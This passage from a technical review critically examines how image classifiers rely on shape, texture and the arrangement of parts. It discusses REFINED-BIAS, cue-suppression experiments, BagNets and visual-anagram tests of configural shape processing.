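Here $N$ is the number of images and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image $i$. Suppose a network ranks the correct class 1st, 2nd and 100th for three shape images. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Its ordinary accuracy would be 1/3, because the 2nd and 100th places would both score zero. If the ranks for three texture images are 1, 4 and 10, the texture sensitivity is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45.

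The benchmark also reports a shape preference, which is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. In this example it is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.45), or 53%. As a ratio, it has the same weakness as the old one, so readers need to see the two sensitivities alongside it.

To check whether people can recognise the cues, the researchers ran an online study with 88 participants. Of these, 66 saw the new images and 22 saw the old ones. Each participant completed 100 tasks, half on shape and half on texture. Fleiss' kappa measures how much people agree, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

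| Images and cue | Human accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Average network accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, shape | 99% | 0.98 | 46% |
| New, texture | 87% | 0.80 | 63% |
| Old, shape | 78% | 0.73 | 4% |
| Old, texture | 42% | 0.29 | 21% |

The new images are clearly easier to recognise, but the comparison favours them. Participants had to find one class in each new image and two in each old one, and any image that mixes two objects is harder to recognise than one with a single cue. People can also identify the new classes from that cue. Some of the improvement therefore comes from removing the conflict between cues and choosing easier classes, and some from drawing the cues more cleanly.

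### Which findings change

The researchers tested 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed in their training. The table shows four of them, with the original shape bias (restricted to 16 categories) next to the new sensitivities.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Original shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
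| Mixed images | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Adversarial training adds small changes to the training images that are calculated to make the network fail. The adversarially trained network in the table has by far the highest original shape bias of the four but the lowest shape sensitivity. By the new measure, it recognises both cues less well than the ordinary network. Across the 12 adversarially trained networks, the new shape preference did not differ significantly from the ordinary network's, while the original score suggested a strong shift towards shape.

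The original score also misses an improvement. Some training recipes blend two photographs or cover parts of them. The network in the third row, trained with one such recipe, is much more sensitive to both cues than the ordinary network, yet its original shape bias is slightly lower. The two networks' recipes also differ in training length and other settings, so blending the photographs may not explain the whole gain.

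The original shape-bias score and the new benchmark disagree in a similar way when a network's numerical precision is reduced. As the researchers cut the precision from 32 bits to 2, the original score rose, although accuracy on photographs fell. The new benchmark showed that sensitivity to both shape and texture fell.

The claim that stylized training makes networks better at recognising shape still holds, at least for contour drawings. So does the finding that networks limited to small patches depend on texture. The BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a texture sensitivity of 0.72 and a shape sensitivity of 0.05. Convolutional networks whose units can draw on a larger area of the image tended to have higher shape sensitivity. But some rankings changed. AlexNet had a higher original shape bias than VGG-16 but a lower shape sensitivity (0.36 against 0.55).

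The new benchmark also shows a more consistent relationship between shape preference and accuracy. With the original score, higher accuracy went with a stronger texture preference among versions of ResNet-50, but with a stronger shape preference across architectures. With the new score, higher accuracy went with a stronger shape preference in both comparisons. These correlations don't show that making a network more sensitive to shape would make it more accurate.

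The ordinary ResNet-50 no longer appears to favour texture, since its two sensitivities are almost equal. But this balance depends on the choice of classes. Ten harder textures would lower the texture sensitivity and make the same network appear to prefer shape. Comparisons between networks on the same images are more reliable than the claim that one network uses both cues equally.

### Objects with one dominant cue

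The researchers validated REFINED-BIAS partly by comparing its results with what they expected, which was that four kinds of training would increase the preference for shape and adversarial training would have no effect. The results matched in all five cases. This test is somewhat circular, because the effect of such training on shape preference is one of the things a benchmark should measure. Several of the groups of networks were also small, with only three networks trained on shape and three trained with contrastive learning, which SimCLR uses.

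The pattern disappeared when the researchers used classes without a dominant cue. With those classes, none of the four kinds of training that should favour shape had a significant effect, but adversarial training did. The researchers conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. Alternatively, their findings may apply only to objects that people recognise mainly by one cue.

Researchers also still disagree about what "shape" means. A network might recognise a contour drawing of an iPod from the dial alone, without using the arrangement of the parts. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) reserves the term "global shape" for that arrangement. *Position*, which defends the original claim, used minimal, tightly controlled images and found that standard convolutional networks favour texture over global shape when the two conflict. It attributes most evidence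 of shape bias to local fragments. A network could therefore do well on contour drawings and still follow texture when it conflicts with global shape.

REFINED-BIAS cannot detect this, because it measures a network's sensitivity to each cue, not how the network combines them. Suppose two networks recognise contours and textures equally well when each cue appears alone, but when the cues disagree, one always follows the contours and the other always follows the texture. Their REFINED-BIAS scores would be identical, while their original shape biases would be 100% and 0%. The benchmark also uses different classes for its shape and texture images, so it doesn't show how a network responds to both cues of the same object. To find the combination rule, an experimenter would need to show the contours and texture of the same classes separately, together and in conflict, while controlling the strength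 of each cue.

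## Removing one cue at a time

Cue-conflict images show which of two conflicting cues a network prefers, but the network may be able to manage without that cue on ordinary images. Cue suppression is meant to show how much the network relies on a cue to recognise ordinary images correctly.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* compares how much people and 12 networks rely on shape, texture and colour by suppressing these cues. It concludes that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts.

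### Suppressing shape, texture and colour

Cutting an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of squares and shuffling them suppresses shape. In a 3 by 3 grid, each square is about 75 pixels wide and can still contain a whole part, such as a dog's head, but the overall outline is lost. This is called suppressing global shape. A 6 by 6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide and also breaks up many of the parts, so it suppresses local shape.

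To suppress texture, the researchers used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and gives more weight to those of a similar colour. The hairs in a patch of fur therefore blend together, while the edge between a dark dog and a light wall mostly remains. To suppress colour, they converted the images to greyscale.

A test on 800 ImageNet photographs checked whether shuffling and filtering each removed one cue while largely preserving the other. The texture score combines the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in its finest patterns. The shape score compares edges and brightness gradients at the same positions before and after the change. Both scores are 1 for an unaltered image. The bilateral filter lowered texture to 0.52 and shape to 0.80. Gaussian blur, the usual kind of blur, removed more texture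 (0.35) but also more shape (0.66). Shuffling on the 6 by 6 grid left texture at 1.00 and lowered shape to 0.18.

The filter leaves about half of the texture by this measure, while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The texture score is also capped at 1, so it would not reflect any fine detail that shuffling adds.

### People and networks on the same images

The main test used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday classes. Most were those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Twenty people saw each photograph once, either unaltered or with one of the four suppressions. Trial timing matched the original cue-conflict experiment, with each image visible for 200 milliseconds. Participants then clicked one of the 16 class names or "not clear". Every 100 trials, an attention check required them to click a particular wrong class.

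For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to a category and counted an answer as correct only if the sum for the right category exceeded 0.5. The table shows retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. (An appendix labels some of the same figures as plain accuracies, but people and the standard ResNet-50 recognised at least 95% of the originals, so for them it makes little difference.)

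| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

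Suppressing local shape reduced accuracy the most in every row of the table. The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy, compared with a fifth when the filter weakened texture. The same architecture did much better with a modern training recipe, which alters images in more varied ways and trains for longer. Some of those alterations erase rectangles or paste in pieces of other photographs. The researchers acknowledge that such training may prepare a network for shuffled images without changing which cues it relies on.

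The 0.5 threshold makes the networks look more fragile than they are. When the researchers took each network's top category instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost as much as people did.

The choice of images probably raised the networks' accuracy, since a network can often still recognise a photograph that has lost some evidence if a ResNet-50 recognised the original with high confidence. Average retained accuracy across all 1,000 ImageNet classes was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Texture therefore matters more on ordinary photographs than the figure of 80% suggests, but local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the classes least affected by shuffling.

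### Photographs, medical images and aerial images

The researchers repeated the experiment with ResNet-50s trained on five datasets in each of three fields. The datasets had different numbers of classes, so the researchers rescaled accuracy to set guessing at 0 and performance on the original images at 1.

On everyday photographs, shuffling again reduced performance by far the most. On medical images, the networks depended more on colour, which often carries diagnostic information in pictures of skin or stained tissue. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to texture, and greyscale conversion also reduced their performance. Many of the classes in these images, such as farmland and residential areas, are repeating patterns with no characteristic outline.

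Training history accounts for some of these differences. Most of the photograph networks had first been trained on ImageNet, while the medical and aerial ones started from scratch. Aerial networks that also started from ImageNet lost up to 20% less when texture or colour was suppressed. The researchers checked the filter's selectivity only on ImageNet photographs, and it may remove more useful detail from an aerial image.

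### What else shuffling changes

Shuffling creates false edges wherever two squares meet that weren't neighbors in the original image. To measure the effect of these edges, the researchers shuffled an image, copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the seams, and pasted them onto the unshuffled original. This image has the false edges, but its parts are still in place.

| Network | Grid | Accuracy with seams only | Accuracy with full shuffling |
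|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 by 4 | 81 | 55 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 by 8 | 54 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 by 8 | 55 | 34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 by 8 | 91 | 35 |

The researchers correctly conclude that false edges alone do not explain the losses, but for some networks they explain a lot. On the 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 lost 46 points from the seams alone, about half of what it lost from full shuffling. The seams account for about two thirds of the loss for the ResNet-50 with modern training, but only about a seventh for ConvNeXtV2. The pasted strips also interrupt some real contours, so part of the seam effect is a loss of shape. Even so, the 28% in the main experiment, which used a grid between these two sizes, probably overstates how much the standard ResNet-50 relies on local shape.

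Shuffling also damages texture. A pattern that repeats every few pixels survives inside a square 37 pixels wide, but the bold markings of a giraffe in close-up may not. The texture score would not detect this damage because it measures the energy of fine detail and the variation within windows of 11 by 11 pixels. Some of the loss attributed to shape may therefore be a loss of coarse texture.

### Matching the damage

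The two losses are also comparable only if the suppressions are similarly strong. A severe shape suppression and a mild texture suppression would make a network look dependent on shape even if it used both cues equally. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* tries to correct for this by measuring how much information about the categories each suppression destroys.

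Its researchers described every image by a fixed set of wavelet features, which record the strength of coarse and fine patterns in different regions. They then computed $J$, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

For instance, if $J$ falls from 2 to 1.5, the semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0.25. The researchers suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly and so creates no seams. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

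The new alterations may explain the reversal as much as the matching does. In a pilot comparison that used one fixed setting for each alteration and no matching, blur already harmed four of the five networks more than distortion did. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Blur also weakens edges, so some of its harm may come from a loss of shape. And equal damage to wavelet features need not mean equal damage to the information that a network or a person could use. Which cue seems to matter more therefore depends on how researchers remove each cue and how they match the damage.

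### Cues that can replace each other

Even a perfectly selective removal can fail to reveal a cue that the network uses. Under the OR rule described earlier, removing either cue alone has no effect, because the other is enough. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar effect inside a small network trained to recognise digits. In one class, the network still classified more than half of the digits correctly after losing either of two units, but got those digits wrong after losing both.

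In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) demonstrated the problem with image cues by training a ResNet-50 to tell land birds from water birds. He pasted photographs of the birds onto land or water scenes and added a watermark to some of them. In training, the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90% of the time. The model was 98.9% accurate on new pictures made in the same way. Accuracy fell to 97.3% when only the watermark pointed to the wrong type, 91.9% when only the background did, and 66.5% when both did. The separate losses add up to less than 9 points, while the joint loss is 32 points.

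These cues were misleading rather than absent, so this is not quite a removal experiment. The large joint loss also doesn't prove that the network followed an OR rule. Alavi shows that a network that adds up the evidence and picks the class with the higher total would behave the same way, because the evidence from the bird itself can outweigh one misleading cue but not always two. In another experiment, networks distinguished cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues, such as a coloured tint or a border. Adding up the effects of single-cue changes on the networks' scores predicted accuracy with several changed cues almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). The effects on the scores were therefore nearly additive, although the losses in accuracy were not.

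Recording scores instead of answers also makes hidden cues easier to find. When the pictures contained eight artificial cues, changing one at random rarely altered the network's answer because the others outweighed it. A test based only on changed answers found no cues in three of five trained networks. A test based on the change in score found all eight.

Average accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on a cue, because removing the cue helps wherever it was misleading. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, removed the background from similar bird pictures. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.0% where the background had matched the bird, but rose from 75.8% to 85.7% in the group of pictures with the most errors. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.7 points.

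A researcher can test whether shape and texture can replace each other by suppressing both in the same photographs. The existing figures already limit the possible results. With local shape suppressed, the standard ResNet-50 keeps only 28% of its original accuracy, so filtering the shuffled images could lower accuracy by at most another 28 points on that scale. Filtering intact photographs lowers it by 20. Measured this way, texture can't have a much larger effect when local shape is suppressed, unless the false edges had already destroyed that effect.

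Global shape, by contrast, has to be tested by making both changes to the same photographs, because shuffling on the 3 by 3 grid alone leaves 83% of the accuracy and filtering alone leaves 80%. If the losses add, about 63% should remain. A much lower figure would mean that the network can often classify a photograph correctly with either cue but fails when both are missing. The class scores would then show whether the cues substitute for each other or the network adds up their evidence.

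*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* includes an experiment that suppresses two cues at a time in everyday photographs, with increasing strength. The ResNet-50 did best when only shape remained, worse when only texture remained, and failed almost completely when only colour remained, so colour can't replace the other two cues. But this ranking doesn't show whether suppressing two cues together reduces performance by more than the sum of the losses from suppressing each one alone. If shape and texture were both strongly suppressed, a network that adds evidence from the two would fail, and so would a network that can use either one alone.

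### Preferring texture without depending on it

In the original experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 followed texture in most conflicts between shape and texture, yet a ResNet-50 with similar training kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture. The two results are compatible. Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, the shape adds 2 to the score for "cat" and the fur adds 3, while the strongest wrong class scores 1.5. If the filter halves the fur's contribution, "cat" still has the highest score, at 3.5. Even without any fur, it would have the highest score, at 2. But if elephant skin replaces the fur and adds 3 to the score for "elephant", the answer changes to "elephant".

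This imaginary network would also recognise the cat from fur alone, with a score of 3. For shuffling to cause such a large loss, it would have to do more than remove shape. For example, false edges and broken patterns might reduce the fur's contribution to below 1.5. The experiment with the pasted seams makes this plausible for at least part of the loss.

The suppression study instead proposes that the network relies on local shape in both cases. Style transfer also copies small contours, so a network that relies on them may choose the texture class when shape and texture conflict. It would also perform well under the bilateral filter, which preserves edges, and badly under shuffling, which cuts through them.

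Applying the bilateral filter to the texture pictures before style transfer would help decide between these explanations. If the network still predicted the texture class about as often, it would probably be responding to contours. If it predicted the shape class instead, fine texture would be the more likely cause of its original predictions.

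## Rearranging the parts of an image

A network could recognise a bicycle by finding wheels, a frame, a saddle and handlebars anywhere in the picture and adding up the evidence from each. It could also use their arrangement, which distinguishes a bicycle from a heap of bicycle parts. Cutting a photograph into squares and shuffling them doesn't show whether a network uses the arrangement, because the shuffling also creates false edges and breaks up patterns, which lower accuracy too. Other researchers have built a network that cannot use the arrangement, to compare with ordinary networks, and have made pictures in which only the arrangement identifies the object.

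### A network that only adds

Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced the network, called BagNet, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. The name refers to the "bag of words", an old way of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order.

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters. Since a 1 by 1 filter ignores neighbouring positions, each unit in the last layer responds only to a small patch of the image, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network describes each patch by 2,048 numbers. It multiplies them by a set of weights for each class, which gives the patch's evidence for that class, and then averages the evidence over all patches:

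$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c^{T}\,h(x_p)$$

Here $x_p$ is patch $p$, $h(x_p)$ is its description, $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, and $N$ is the number of patches.

The evidence from all $N$ patches forms a heatmap, and the class score is the heatmap's average. The map therefore shows exactly how the network combines the patches. If the evidence from one patch falls by some amount, the score falls by $1/N$ of that amount, whatever the other patches contain. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

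The map doesn't explain how the pixels within a patch produce its evidence, because $h$ is itself a deep network. A patch might contain both a bit of outline and a bit of fur, and the map doesn't show how much each contributed. But the patches are small enough that looking at those with the most evidence is often informative. For the tench, a large fish, the evidence often came from fingers against a greenish background, since people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. Book jackets scored highly because of their text, and the network confused them with printed T-shirts.

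With patches of 17 pixels, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%. Most ImageNet photographs can thus be classified without information about how larger parts fit together, though a network able to use this information may still use it.

### Masking several squares at once

Brendel and Bethge tested how far ordinary networks add evidence in the same way. They divided each image into a grid of squares and covered every second square in every second row with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of the image. They covered these squares one at a time and then all together. Let $\ell(x)$ be the class score for image $x$, and $\delta_i$ the change that covers square $i$. In a BagNet,

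$$\ell(x) - \ell\Bigl(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Bigr) = \sum_i \bigl[\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\bigr]$$

provided the squares are farther apart than the width of a patch. The left side is the loss from covering all the squares together, and the right side is the sum of the separate losses. With only two squares, the right side minus the left side is the contrast that distinguished the AND, OR and averaging rules.

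For each network, Brendel and Bethge calculated the correlation between the two sides. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart interacted little. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

A high correlation is weak evidence that a network adds the effects of separate squares, as Anderson showed for human judgements. If the loss from covering all the squares were always exactly twice the sum of the separate losses, the correlation would be perfect despite a strong interaction. A low correlation does rule out adding, so the evidence that deeper networks don't add is firmer than the evidence that VGG-16 does.

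In a second test, Brendel and Bethge examined whether ordinary networks depend on the same parts of an image as BagNets. They masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that scored highest on a heatmap, about 13% of the image, and measured how much probability the network still gave the leading class. For ResNet-50, this probability averaged 26% with the map from the 17-pixel BagNet, 49% with Integrated Gradients, and 38% with DeepLIFT, the best of the four attribution methods they tried. The BagNet thus located the important parts better than methods that had access to ResNet-50's weights. However, networks can depend on the same parts and still combine them by different rules.

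Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with software that preserves a picture's Gram matrices, which keeps its local patterns but not its layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these pictures much harder to recognise. This result may not extend to other networks, because the software matches image statistics as measured by the network's own features, and they point out that it doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets.

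### Silhouettes with one half reversed

Silhouettes have no internal texture, so they allow a more direct test of shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) altered silhouettes in two ways. Scrambling the parts while keeping many of the local edges reduced human accuracy to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the local contours changed but the overall shape stayed the same, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), the earlier study used only silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, which may have favoured objects with distinctive local details, such as an unusual beak.

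One suggested explanation is that the networks don't separate objects from their background. An object's boundary would then matter no more than any other edge, including those within a patch of fur.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, made a simpler change to animal silhouettes. They cut each one in half horizontally, flipped the lower half left to right, and rejoined the halves, so an animal's front legs might be under its rump. York University, where Elder works, calls these figures "Frankensteins". People recognised them less well than the originals, but convolutional networks did about equally well on both. Changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not make them sensitive to how the parts were arranged.

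*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* criticises this test because reversing half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and because black-and-white silhouettes can obscure subtle differences in arrangement.

Another difficulty is that altering the image does not change the correct answer. A network might respond to a bear's reversed legs by lowering its score for "bear", but still choose "bear" because no other class fits better. Its accuracy would then be unchanged.

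### Two animals from sixteen pieces

Visual anagrams avoid this difficulty because the correct answer changes with the arrangement. Each anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. In one arrangement the pieces might show a wolf, and in the other an elephant.

The researchers adapted a method by Daniel Geng and colleagues that uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. For an anagram, the software first picks a random rearrangement $\Pi$ of a 4 by 4 grid. At each step $t$, the model estimates the noise in the current picture $z_t$, given a prompt for a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces and estimates the noise again, given a prompt for an elephant. The software moves the pieces of the second estimate back to their original places and adds the two estimates:

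$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon(z_t,\text{wolf}) + \Pi^{-1}\bigl[\epsilon(\Pi(z_t),\text{elephant})\bigr]$$

Removing this combined noise makes the picture more wolf-like in one arrangement and more elephant-like in the other. A dark curve might serve as both the wolf's back and the elephant's trunk. A second diffusion stage enlarges the result from 64 by 64 to 256 by 256 pixels. Every prompt specifies a painting with "simple black paint texture on a grey background", so colour and material don't reveal the animal.

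The test set contains 72 pairs drawn from nine classes: bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $f$ is the network's answer, $y$ is the correct class, and the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would get both answers right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%, which is less than one pair in 72.

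A network that ignored the arrangement completely would give the same answer to both pictures. It could still name up to half of the individual pictures correctly, but its CSS would be zero. Unlike the shape bias, the CSS can't rise just because a network gets worse at recognising textures.

The pieces differ slightly between the two pictures by the time they reach most networks. The researchers crop the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, removing 16 pixels from each side, so a piece at the edge of one picture loses a strip that it keeps in the middle of the other. The lost strips are probably mostly background.

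### Scores of 86 networks

The researchers tested 86 trained networks. For most networks, they gave each animal the highest score among its ImageNet classes, then chose the animal with the highest score. For SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text, they compared each picture with text prompts for the nine animals.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4% | 2.8% |
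| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% |

ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The version trained with labels and the SigLIP version are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the SigLIP version solved 56 pairs and the labeled version solved 17. DINOv2 is a transformer trained without labels, partly by matching its output for a small crop of a photograph to a second network's output for a larger crop. An ordinary ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs, a CSS of 16.7%. This is low but far above chance, so even this network makes some use of the arrangement.

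The BagNets solved only one to four pairs. The researchers take this as evidence that networks can't solve the anagrams from the edges where two pieces meet. The evidence is less clear for the largest BagNet, because random guessing would get four or more pairs right only about 1% of the time. A 33-pixel patch is also only about half as wide as a 64-pixel puzzle piece, so these results don't rule out that a network with a wider view recognises a tiger from two or three adjoining pieces without using the rest.

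People also took the test. They saw each of the 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds, then noise for 500 milliseconds, and chose one of nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score. The study calls this score an approximate baseline, shows it only as a line in a graph, and doesn't state how many people took part.

To check whether 72 pairs were enough, the researchers generated 1,440 and tested all the networks again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, so the rankings probably don't depend on a few odd pictures. However, the larger set has the same artificial style.

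The CSS correlates with the accuracy-corrected shape bias at 0.64, so each score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Stylized training, adversarial training and a technique that keeps only the most active units in each layer all raised the shape bias considerably but raised the CSS little or not at all. The result for stylized training adds to the evidence from REFINED-BIAS, where such training improved the recognition of contour drawings. The networks may have become better at recognising pieces of contour without getting better at using how those pieces are arranged.

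The CSS also correlated more strongly than the shape bias with robustness to noise (0.81 versus 0.62) and with reliance on the foreground object (0.76 versus 0.32). Large networks with extensive training may do well on many tests, so these correlations don't show that using the arrangement makes a network robust.

### Training and position codes

The researchers attribute the high scores mainly to training that rewards a network for relating parts of an image to the whole, as DINOv2's crop-matching does. Training on captions could have a similar effect, because a caption describes the whole picture while the network often sees only a crop. But SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 trained with labels also differ in their training images and in how the researchers obtained answers from them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

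How a transformer encodes position also affects its score. A transformer receives its patches as a list, so it needs a code for each patch's position. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position in the image. Rotary codes instead make the attention between two patches depend on their relative positions. With rotary codes, a ViT-B/16 trained with labels scored 51.4%, compared with 23.6% for the standard version. Another type of relative code gave 38.9%. If the networks' training was otherwise the same, the position code explains about half of the gap between the standard version and SigLIP.

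### Attention to distant patches

The anagram study also altered the networks to find out where they use the arrangement of an image's parts. DINOv2-B/14 divides a picture into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. In one layer at a time, the researchers let each patch use information only from nearby patches, at most one or two steps away, counted horizontally and vertically, or, in a second condition, only from patches farther away. They did not restrict the class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information from all the patches for the final answer.

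When patches in a middle layer could draw only on their neighbours, the CSS collapsed. The same restriction lowered the score less in early and late layers. When patches could draw only on distant patches, the score hardly changed in any layer. The ViT-B/16 trained with labels was less sensitive to the loss of distant patches. The researchers conclude that interactions over more than two steps are necessary and sufficient for the score.

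That conclusion is too strong, because the first restriction blocked far more patches than the second. At most 13 of the 256 patches, including the patch itself, lie within two steps, so the first restriction blocked at least 243 patches and the second at most 13. Blocking 243 patches at random would show how much of the damage is due to distance. Two steps also cover only 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece, so many of the "distant" patches belong to the same piece.

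Comparing internal states, with nothing blocked, supports the importance of the middle layers. The researchers measured how similarly a network represents two pictures that share their pieces but show different animals, and two that show the same animal but share no pieces. EVA-CLIP G/14, a large transformer trained with text, has a CSS of 77.8%. In its early layers, pictures with shared pieces were the most similar. Showing the same animal began to matter just past the midpoint, and sharing pieces made no difference by the last layers. In ResNet-50, pictures with shared pieces were the most similar throughout the network.

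In a follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that networks with a high CSS preserve patch positions accurately into their deeper layers, while the representation of each patch's content includes more and more of its surroundings.

### Using the arrangement without interactions

A high CSS shows that a network uses the arrangement, but many different functions could produce it. The network need not even combine the pieces in a complicated way. Imagine one that adds up evidence like a BagNet but lets the evidence depend on where each piece is:

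$$s_c = \sum_{j=1}^{16} v_c(x_j, q_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is a piece, $q_j$ is its position, and $v_c$ is the evidence that the piece gives for class $c$ at that position. A dark curve might add 2 to the "wolf" score when it is at the top of the picture and 2 to the "elephant" score when it is at the bottom. This network could solve every anagram even though no piece affects the contribution of another. A second network might use an AND rule that requires a head to be attached to a body, and both networks could have a CSS of 100%.

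Moving the whole animal sideways would help tell the two networks apart, since the first depends on fixed positions and the second on how the parts relate. Another test would exchange two pieces, then two others, then both pairs at once. For the first network, exchanging both pairs changes the score by the sum of the changes from exchanging each pair alone. For the second, the change can differ from that sum, for example if either exchange alone separates the head from the body. But exchanging pieces creates false edges, as shuffling does. The gain from rotary codes suggests that relations between patches matter, but it doesn't show which ones matter or how the network combines them.

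Heatmaps of the anagrams don't settle this either. The researchers made Integrated Gradients maps for DINOv2-B/14, then rearranged one picture's map in the same way that its pieces are rearranged to form the other picture. The result did not match the other picture's map. In a BagNet, the evidence for a fixed class would largely move with the pieces. But if each map explains the network's output for its own picture, one map shows evidence for a wolf and the other shows evidence for an elephant. Such maps could differ even in a network that only adds up evidence from separate pieces.

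The pictures are also a narrow sample, because they are all generated paintings of animals, limited to what the diffusion model can draw. A low score may partly reflect a network's difficulty with this style. The researchers reply that even networks with a low CSS can recognise individual anagram pictures. This shows that the networks can handle the style at least some of the time, but a network could recognise half of the pictures without using the arrangement.

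The pieces of an anagram are designed not to identify the animal, but a piece of an ordinary photograph often does. A network may therefore be able to use the arrangement of the pieces but rarely need it for ordinary photographs. In the suppression experiment, for example, coarse shuffling only slightly reduced the accuracy of both people and the CLIP transformer.

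## Changing one property in steps

An experimenter can change one property in many small steps to find where a network's accuracy starts to fall and how fast. Suppressing a cue at only one or two strengths shows just that accuracy falls. For a classifier, the small steps give a psychometric curve. For a depth network, they give a curve of estimated distances, which the experimenter can compare with the curve that a particular rule predicts.

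### Threshold and slope

Suppose an experimenter blurs photographs by increasing amounts. A common formula for the share of correct answers at blur level $s$ is

$$p(s) = g + (1-g)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-s}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the accuracy of pure guessing and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold $m$ is the blur at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect, which is 75% with two possible answers and just over 50% with 1,000. The smaller the spread $\sigma$, the more abruptly accuracy falls around the threshold.

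When a person takes the test, part of the spread comes from noise in perception, and the same person may recognise a blurred dog in one trial and miss it in the next. An ordinary classifier has no such noise, so its curve for a single photograph is typically a step, with correct answers up to some level of blur and wrong ones beyond it. Researchers get a smooth curve by using many photographs, because the level at which the classifier fails varies between them. If these levels follow a normal distribution, $m$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The slope then reflects differences among the photographs rather than the network's uncertainty, so a more uniform set would give the same network a steeper curve.

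The number of images limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. If a network classifies half of 1,000 images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points. With 40 images, it is about 8 percentage points.

### Curves for objects and faces

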